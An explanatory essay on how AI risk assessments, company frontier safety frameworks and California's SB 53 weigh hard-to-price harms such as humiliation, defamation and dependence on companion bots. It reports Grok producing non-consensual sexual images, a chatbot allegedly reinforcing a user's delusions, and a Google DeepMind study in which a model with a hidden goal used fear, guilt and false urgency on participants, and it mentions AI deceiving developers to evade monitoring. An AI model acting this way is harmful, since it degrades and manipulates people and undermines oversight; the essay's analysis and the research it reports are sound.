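# How AI risk assessments weigh harms that are hard to price

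## Which harms resist a price, and why?

An AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how much it would matter. Companies carry out these assessments under their own safety policies, some laws require them, and economists do something similar when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Assessors in each case have to compare very different harms. They may give too little weight to humiliation, ruined reputations and lasting distress simply because these harms, unlike stolen money, a wrecked car or a death, have no familiar price or count.

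Government officials struggled to price some harms long before chatbots existed. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) by Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012.

### Dignity, reputation and mental health

A dignitary harm is a wrong to a person's standing as someone owed respect, whether or not the person loses money. Examples include degradation, discrimination and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The British MP Jess Asato says that in January 2026 somebody used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make pictures of her in a bikini after she had criticised deepfake pornography. "It is like somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent," she said when she sued in June, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing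 Elon Musk's company over fake Grok* (2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that her claim also cites a video that, she says, showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. Two American attorneys general have also sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

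Reputational harm is damage to what others believe about a person, typically through false statements. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction. The applicant doesn't get the job and never finds out why. In a real US case, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI. Google tried to get out of the case in July 2026 and failed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one of the contested points, how Starbuck could prove "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that American libel law requires when the plaintiff is a public figure. Proving actual malice would establish Google's fault, but not how much damage the false statements did, which is often harder to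 determine.

Psychological harm is distress, dependence or mental illness that an event or a product causes or makes worse. Suppose a lonely man signs up for a companion bot, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. At first he talks to it for half an hour in the evening. A year later he talks to it most of the night, has stopped answering his friends and panics when the service goes down. The damage built up over many conversations, and no single one caused it. Some alleged cases are far more acute. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* (2026) reports a wrongful-death suit in which a family accuses OpenAI's chatbot of reinforcing a woman's delusions and so contributing to her suicide. Every assessor knows how to count a death, but there is no such count for the delusions that came before it.

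One event can cause all of these harms, but they are worth distinguishing. A fake sexual image may damage its subject's reputation if people believe it, and may make her ill. Even if every viewer knows the image is fake and her health doesn't suffer, somebody has still degraded her, and that degradation is the dignitary harm.

### Counting a harm and pricing it

Quantifying a harm means counting or measuring it, and monetising it means converting that measure into money. Sunstein's examples show that an assessor can do either one without the other. An agency may be able to estimate how many rapes a new prison rule would prevent but have no confidence in any dollar figure for a rape. Or it may know that each unit of some benefit is worth $5,000 but have no idea how many units a rule will produce. The distinction matters for AI because people often say "we can't quantify it" in both situations.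 A platform could count the fake nude images that its users make today, even if nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm each one does to its subject.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws a different distinction, between tangible and intangible harm. A harm is tangible if it is material, so that a third party can observe it, verify it afterwards and judge with certainty whether it occurred. Injury, financial loss and property damage qualify. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, although its cause and consequences may be visible. In the paper's example, a child sees a violent video. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears, but the harm could occur without tears or an onlooker, and nobody could confirm it later the way a doctor confirms a broken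 arm.

CSET separates tangible from intangible harm by whether people can observe it, which only roughly matches whether the harm has a price. Hoffmann and Frase note that tangible harm is "usually quantifiable" and that people can often express it in money. But they count death as tangible, although it has no market price, and theft of intellectual property as intangible, although companies buy and sell intellectual property. Harm of one kind can also lead to harm of the other. For example, a person in distress may pay for therapy, and an assessor who records only the bill will count the financial loss but miss the distress that caused it.

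Many incidents cause both tangible and intangible harm. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* describes how the Dutch tax authority, relying on a risk-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and pushed many into debt, which is a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a warning sign, so immigrant families came under suspicion disproportionately often, and CSET classes that disparate treatment as intangible. The debts can be counted in money, but it is less clear how to price being suspected by the state because of a second nationality.

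Some evidence suggests that intangible harms are harder to record consistently. When CSET's annotators reviewed about 100 AI incidents, they agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. People could reasonably disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or caused the referee emotional distress. This is one team's experience with one set of incidents, but *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) also warns that tangible and intangible impacts are harder to tell apart than they look. It adds that records are also poor because, without reporting rules, developers have little incentive to acknowledge harms that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity.

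### How a death acquires a price

Assessors define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If both are numbers, they can be multiplied, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $50. This lets assessors compare a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, but they have to measure severity in some unit. Money is the obvious unit for financial losses, but economists had to construct one for death.

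The value of a statistical life is based on willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to avoid a harm or gain a benefit. Most people would give everything they had to escape certain death, so economists look at small risks instead. In Sunstein's example, people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. If 100,000 people each face that risk, together they would pay $9 million to remove it, which would prevent one death among them on average. That $9 million is the value of a statistical life, and it was roughly the figure that American agencies used in 2014. It describes what many people will each pay for a little more safety, and Sunstein insists that it does not put a price on any particular person.

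*Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how federal agencies settled on one uniform value for a statistical life, though the evidence for that value is less firm than the convention. Some of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, and Sunstein grants that such choices are very noisy, because a car worker may not know how dangerous the factory is and has many other reasons for taking the job. Agencies also have figures for many lesser injuries. The Environmental Protection Agency's list, in the numbers that Sunstein gave in 2014, ran from $430 for an emergency visit for asthma to between $100,000 and $200,000 for a heart attack that the patient survives. Officials have no such standard figure for the harm done by a fake sexual image.

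Harms that have a unit can still be hard to estimate. Catastrophic AI risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, are among the hardest, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a probability. Sunstein discusses the same problem for terrorism and financial crises. Sometimes officials can list the possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is, and in extreme cases they cannot even list the outcomes.

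An agreed unit of harm helps even when the probability of the harm is unknown. Suppose, with Sunstein's numbers, that a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and that a rule to prevent one costs $5 billion. The rule pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 200 chance of averting a crisis. Regulators call this breakeven analysis. Nobody may know whether the real chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000, but everyone knows that the question is whether it reaches 1 in 200. The same reasoning works for deaths. Humiliation presents the opposite problem. A company may know exactly how often its image tool undresses real people and still be unable to do the calculation, because there is no accepted unit for how bad each case is. The important distinction is therefore whether a harm has an agreed unit, since probabilities can be uncertain either way.

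### Three objections to putting a number on it

People who object that a harm "can't be quantified" may mean quite different things. Sunstein separates three objections.

The simplest reason a harm is hard to price is that regulators lack the facts. They may not know how many people a rule would help, or what those people would pay for the help. For example, they may not know what people would pay to protect their privacy online. Sunstein treats this lack of information as the central problem, and more research could in principle solve it.

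Another objection is that a price would be the wrong basis for policy even if everyone knew it. Suppose that people who use wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms. It would be absurd for the government to provide the access and then charge them for it, since disability law exists to give them a right. It is harder to say whether officials should count the benefit at $200 per person. What people will pay depends partly on how much money they have. Sunstein gives the example of prisoners, who would offer little for protection from rape because they have little money. Access might also improve the lives of wheelchair users by far more than it costs everyone else, in ways that $200 does not capture. In later work, Sunstein accepts that examining people's welfare directly would be better in principle, but considers it too difficult in practice to replace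 cost-benefit analysis in most cases.

The most philosophical objection is that dignity and money are too different in kind to compare, so no sum is equivalent to dignity. Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind, and quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, overlooked honour and the sense of personal dignity. His practical answer is that a government pursuing a goal will spend some particular amount on it, whether or not anyone admits to a trade-off, and numbers make the trade-off visible. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to his article in the California Law Review, welcomes the attempt but still describes cost-benefit analysis as "a cold tool".

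These objections apply differently to the three AI examples. The false accusation is hard to price mainly because facts are missing. A newspaper knows roughly how many copies it sold, but a chatbot gives its answer to one user at a time, and the accused person may never learn who read it, who believed it or which job offers were lost because of it. The company's logs might supply some of these facts. If somebody did establish them, much of the loss could be measured in money, as lost wages and customers, but the cooling of old friendships could not.

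The facts about the sexual image are often easier to establish, since investigators can find the image and sometimes count its viewers, but the harm is hard to price. Sunstein asks whether willingness to pay is the right measure for protection against assault, and Asato's comparison with being stripped in the street raises the same doubt. Asking what she would pay to keep Grok from undressing her treats her as a customer for something she is already owed. The objection that the goods are not comparable also applies here. Stanciuc reports that, besides damages, Asato wants a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully and an order for permanent technical safeguards. More money would not obviously replace either, though her claim for damages suggests that money is still relevant.

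Dependence on a companion bot is hard to price because facts are missing and because the objection that price is the wrong basis is especially awkward here. The harm builds up slowly, and the user may have been lonely before using the bot, so it is hard to tell how much the bot caused. A man who panics when the service goes down would pay a great deal to keep it, so a willingness-to-pay study would count his dependence as a benefit. Sunstein notes a related problem with decisions that transform a person's preferences. The person may judge the change by different standards before and after it, and cost-benefit analysis has trouble choosing between those standards. The claim that the goods are not comparable has less force here, because agencies already price other chronic illnesses and could do the same for a diagnosed depression.

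### When a low weight is a mistake

A harm that is hard to price can still be small. The bald referee, for example, may have laughed about the camera and forgotten it. If every low weight counted as a bias, the suspicion that AI risk assessments underweight such harms would be true by definition and not worth investigating. A stricter definition is that an assessor underweights a harm by giving it less influence on a decision than it would have under the assessor's own stated aims or in the considered judgement of the people affected.

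Those two standards can lead to different conclusions. A company that promises to protect people from degradation falls short of its own aims if it releases an image tool without checking whether it will undress them. It would not fall short if it had said from the start that it would assess only threats of mass death, but the people in the pictures may still judge, after thinking it over, that it should have looked. Relying on people's considered judgment can rule out some harms and reveal others. Someone who is furious about a rude answer may agree a week later that it was trivial, while a user who is attached to a companion bot may deny a harm that he recognises once he has stopped using it.

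It is hard to tell from outside how much a harm influences a decision, but three tests help, and they apply to company policies, statutes and courts. Does the assessor list the harm? Does the assessor measure it, in money or any other unit? Can the harm change the decision by itself, when nobody has died or lost money?

An institution can pass some of these tests and not others. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates incidents from a public database, lists psychological harm as one of 13 categories and grades its severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Because the scale rates individual incidents, it suits a sudden crisis better than gradual dependence, and its ratings don't determine whether a product goes on sale. British law on deepfakes shows the opposite pattern. In 2025 Parliament made it illegal to create or request a deepfake image of an adult without that person's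 consent, as ABC News notes. The ban applies without anyone having to put a price on the humiliation.

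## Which harms count in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for finding and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Companies use these frameworks to state in advance which dangers could make them delay a model or keep it from the public. A harm left out of a framework may still matter to the company, but it has to influence the release in some other way.

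### From a risk category to a release decision

Companies follow roughly the same steps. They choose categories of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds within each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, defines these thresholds as levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Companies then test new models against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, they add safeguards or hold the model back.

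Biological weapons are the clearest example of a harm that counts in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI tests for this across five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. If a model reached the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

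Companies have held models back over safety concerns. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models because it wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

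Capability thresholds concern what a model can do. That makes sense for weapons, because a model that is more capable in biology can give more dangerous help. It makes less sense when a chatbot falsely says that someone was convicted of fraud, because this is an error that testing for dangerous capabilities would not reveal. Dependence on a companion bot is somewhere in between, since a bot that is better at conversation may also be harder to give up.

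### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the most explicit rules for which risks to include. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five criteria below. The last two columns apply the criteria to the false accusation and to the man's gradual dependence on a companion bot.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | False accusation | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The path to a lost job is clear, but the path to severe harm is not | The path exists if enough users become seriously ill |
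| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Testers can count invented crimes, but they would be measuring errors | Difficult before release, because the harm takes months to develop |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which severe harm occurs | Almost certainly fails | Depends on whether mental illness counts as grave injury |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Doubtful, since people have always spread false accusations | Doubtful, since people already became dependent on games and social media |
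| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Arguably passes | Probably fails |

The severity criterion excludes the most harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths, injuries and economic losses all have agreed units. Damage to a reputation can count only through the money the person loses, not through lost friendships. If each false accusation cost its victim $50,000 in wages, a chatbot would have to falsely accuse four million people to cause $200 billion of damage.

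Dependence could come closer to meeting the severity criterion. Suppose that 20 million people use companion bots and that one in 2,000, or 10,000 people, develops severe depression as a result. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether a mental illness can be a grave injury. If it can, 10,000 cases are well above "thousands", and the harm meets the criterion without a monetary estimate.

It would probably still fail the last criterion, because the man's dependence grows over a year and treatment or a change to the product might help him. OpenAI's rule therefore excludes slow harm of any size as long as somebody could feasibly remedy it. It makes sense to treat slow harms differently, because a company has time to notice them and respond, whereas it may have no time once a pandemic has begun. But the company has to look for them, since a user who enjoys talking to a bot all night won't file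 a complaint.

The false accusation fits this criterion better. The applicant loses the job at once, and nobody can correct the chatbot's answer for all its other readers without knowing who they are. A fake sexual image is a stronger case still, because investigators can count such images, the subject may feel the harm immediately, and AI arguably lets people make them more cheaply and in greater numbers than earlier tools did. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include humiliation, so a million such images would count only for the physical injuries and financial losses that followed.

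### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Earlier versions of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. This category was much closer to psychological harm than the others, but the April 2025 version removed it.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks don't fit its framework's criteria, which are tied to its definition of severe harm. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for content provenance, which means recording where a piece of media came from. It left the rest to other policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also bans using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It said it would keep studying its models'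 persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so persuasion's failure to meet them is a weaker reason for removing it than it seems. The criteria may still be sound, but the case for removal depends on whether thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is the right standard for persuasion.

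The new version of OpenAI's framework also created "research categories" for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into these categories, but not persuasion. This committed it to develop its account of the nuclear and radiological danger and work on better tests.

The substitutes are also mostly about politics. A ban on campaigning doesn't protect a lonely man from a bot that makes him feel guilty when he says goodnight. Provenance labels don't help him either, because he already knows he is talking to a machine. Only the research on relational capabilities and emotional well-being clearly concerns him, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI may release.

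OpenAI's position has some merit, because persuasion is ordinary and often useful, and a threshold for "too persuasive" might catch a model that is simply good at explaining evidence. A company can also take down an influence operation after it starts, which it can't do with a released virus. Google took the opposite view five months later and added a persuasion category to its own framework, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported.

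### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Manipulation has since reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside the first. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the first document does. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

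A billion dollars is less than a hundredth of the sum in the Preparedness Framework, but harm is still measured in deaths and money. The harm must also come from a "single incident", whereas chatbots defame people one at a time and dependence develops separately in each user. Even if false accusations caused $1 billion in total losses, those losses would come from thousands of incidents, each too small to meet the threshold.

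OpenAI presents these figures only as examples of severe harm. It lists four risk categories: cyber offence, loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. In principle, that description could cover a companion bot that uses guilt to keep its user talking, but OpenAI's own examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

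This framework lists a form of manipulation, but OpenAI barely measures it there. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories and is still in the early stages of an approach to manipulation. Each of the other three has three tiers of rising capability, with examples, while manipulation has only a short note that calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, but it still defined them. It seems to treat manipulation differently because it thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

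Because manipulation has no tiers, it is hard to see how it could change a release decision. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Staff can compare a model's cyber capability with a written description of each tier, but they have no such description for manipulation, so an employee who objected to a release on those grounds would have to argue from general judgement.

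### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has gone further. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", which are thresholds beyond which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. One is for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with it in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory as well.

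On paper, manipulation alone can stop a release. If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind has to add safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model is released to the wider public. The threshold doesn't require that anyone has already died or lost money, but the harm has to be expected at severe scale, and Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "severe".

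The April 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. So far Google DeepMind has set them only for CBRN weapons and for the risk that a model undermines human control. Psychological harm seems to fit the category too, since it may be serious for many people without being a catastrophe. But the new rule adds scrutiny for a model that could enable a smaller chemical attack, not for one that could manipulate people on a smaller scale. Cyberattacks have no tracked level either, so the gap isn't limited to harms that are hard to price. Google DeepMind says it may add more levels later.

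Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against model theft for each threshold. Here too, it argues that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself, so very costly security would not be justified. It nonetheless recommends the same level for manipulation as for the other misuse categories, weapons and cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind has also shown that researchers can measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It distinguishes outcome harm, which occurs when manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off, from process harm. Process harm is the wrong of trying to get around someone's ability to reason, whether or not the attempt works.

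Each participant first rated a view or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated their support for a policy in the public policy studies, how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one in the finance studies, and their preference between two dietary supplements in the health studies. About a third of participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

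Afterwards the participants gave their rating again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both versions were more likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views, to reverse them and to get people to stake their bonus. Both versions also beat the cards on several measures in public policy. The results for health were much weaker, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The health comparison may understate what a model could do, because the health cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive.

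To measure process harm, the researchers used another AI model to search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When the tested model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the more manipulative version was no better at changing people's minds about public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning other people or groups was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers need to measure manipulation attempts and their effects separately.

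Process harm is close to dignitary harm, because in both cases the wrong lies in how somebody treats a person, whatever the material result. The 8.8% figure measures such wrongs without giving them a monetary value. But Google DeepMind's threshold covers changes in beliefs and behaviour that lead to harm on a severe scale. A model that constantly tried to manipulate people but always failed would do a great deal of process harm without reaching that threshold.

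The outcome figures also have limits. Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily harm them, since a participant who moved money into the safer fund may have made a sensible choice. The study compared conversations with one-sided cards, so the results show how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material, not the model's total influence. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't cause anyone real harm. They also tested only short conversations with strangers, and they leave mental health, companionship and romance, the areas that would include the man with the companion bot, for future work. In Google DeepMind's own account of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

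Google now tests for harmful manipulation as part of its release process. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives harmful manipulation its own assessment, which includes a section on independent external testing. The report's evaluation of safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but none on manipulation. Google's framework requires such safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so a model below the manipulation threshold would not need them.

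### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the narrowest scope of the three. It covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic explains as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately gives no number of deaths or dollars. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

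The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the institutions that rely on them, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The more demanding weapons threshold refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The policy treats deception and manipulation as steps an AI system might take toward a catastrophe, and it has no threshold for harm to the person being manipulated.

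Anthropic also says that its risk reports will explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training or releasing them. The benefits and risks may differ in scope, because the policy considers only catastrophic risks but sets no minimum size for a benefit. An assessor who applied these definitions literally could count the comfort that a companion bot gives a lonely user but would leave out the user's dependence on it.

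Even the catastrophic thresholds are less binding than they used to be. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if only the careful companies pause, the careless ones will set the pace. GovAI thinks it's better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

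Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It does not name harmful manipulation as one of the risks.

METR lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies with frameworks built around severe risk, and OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria. xAI is a more revealing comparison because its chatbot, Grok, is at the centre of Jess Asato's case. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months after the images of Asato, xAI assesses three capabilities under its frontier framework: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Fake sexual images fit none of these categories, however many Grok produces. They may be an example of malicious use, which xAI assesses elsewhere in the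 same document.

### Do other policies cover the rest?

The companies can reasonably reply that these documents were never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI says that its wider safety work deals with many harms below its threshold, and that the threshold is high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with Claude. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on frontier safety, so it isn't surprising that their documents are similar.

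The case for limiting these frameworks to catastrophic harms is strongest when the harms are sudden and irreversible. A company can correct a false statement or change a companion bot after release, but it can't reverse a pandemic. If every possible harm could delay a model's release, the few people who understand biological weapons might have to spend their time reviewing minor harms such as rude answers. The expected harm from a catastrophe can also be very large. A 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, or $9 billion at $9 million per statistical life, which equals the harm from 180,000 false accusations valued at $50,000 each.

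That calculation supports giving catastrophes more attention, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller harms. A product with a very large number of users could conceivably produce 180,000 false accusations. On an expected-value view, these would matter as much as the pandemic risk, but they would not count under OpenAI's single-incident figure.

So the defence depends on what the other policies can do, especially whether they can stop a release. OpenAI says it will instead handle persuasion through rules for the model's behaviour, bans on certain uses, research and investigations of misuse, but it doesn't mention any power to hold back a model. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, also without saying that the policy can hold back a model. Google DeepMind says considerations outside its framework may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires. Within the framework,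 however, a model that reaches none of the thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk for release.

Any of these companies could still delay a model because it defamed people or made users dependent, and some of their staff might insist on it. But the companies have published no threshold at which they would do so. Outsiders can point to a broken commitment if a company releases a model that can help novices make nerve gas, but not if it releases one that it knows is unusually good at keeping lonely people up late using it.

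AI companies can also measure harms under their other policies. Before the American midterm elections, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About two in every 100,000 conversations included requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. This is a useful count of a harm that has no price, and Anthropic made it outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it measures what users asked for after the model was available.

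Usage policies also work much better for some harms than for others, because they are rules for users. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has broken no rule, and neither has the applicant harmed by its answer. A man who talks to his companion bot until morning is using the product as its makers intended. Neither case involves a user to ban, so any remedy has to come from changes to the model or the product. Usage policies are designed to catch users like the person who asks for a fake sexual image of an MP, but suspending the account comes too late to protect the MP unless the company has also built the model to refuse.

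## Which harms count under frontier AI laws and incident rules?

A law could require companies to assess harms that their own safety frameworks leave out. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most capable AI models, and the EU's AI Act also has rules for them. These laws require companies to assess certain risks before releasing a model and report certain incidents afterwards. A few definitions determine which harms count.

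The Grok images are a good test of those definitions because Jess Asato was far from the only target. Thousands of people, acting separately, used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the research group AI Forensics that put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. A full day at that rate would produce about 160,000 images. The images can be counted, but most of the harm was probably to people's dignity and mental health rather than to their bodies or finances.

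### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material and must meet conditions about size and cause.

The size condition is met if the model would play a material part in killing or causing "serious injury" to more than 50 people, or in property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident. The cause condition is that, in that incident, the model does at least one of these things:

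- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Grok images would not have been a catastrophe under SB 53 even if they had put 51 women in hospital, because they don't meet the law's cause condition. Users asked for the images, so Grok wasn't acting alone or escaping anyone's control, and making a sexual image isn't one of the listed crimes.

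The same condition excludes some deaths. Suppose 60 users of a companion bot killed themselves after it encouraged them to. Encouraging suicide isn't on the list of crimes, and the deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents. Deaths are the easiest harm to count, so the lack of an agreed unit can't be the only reason SB 53 leaves harms out. Whether the law covers a harm also depends heavily on how the harm happens.

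Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in "death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes "death or bodily injury".
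- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last kind requires no actual harm. The clause on stolen weights doesn't cover financial loss, so a theft that led to $10 million in fraud but no deaths or injuries would not qualify. SB 53's whistleblower section has a slightly different definition, which includes property damage after a theft of weights.

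SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. So a catastrophic risk can stop a release only through rules the company wrote. Even if a company added rules on sexual images to its framework, they might not be enforceable under the law, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

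Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can suggest that the law should apply to more companies, but its review doesn't cover the list of harms.

California's legislators could fairly reply that they didn't set out to regulate humiliation. Their stated concerns were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws intact. Given those aims, the law doesn't underweight dignitary harm, but the women in the pictures might still think a law about the dangers of the most advanced AI should have covered them.

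### Could "serious injury" include mental injury?

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". The best argument that it includes mental injury is that other clauses use narrower terms. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control refer to "bodily injury", and another requires developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". Courts often assume that legislators who use different words mean different things. If "serious injury" meant only physical injury, the word "physical" in the 24-hour clause would add nothing.

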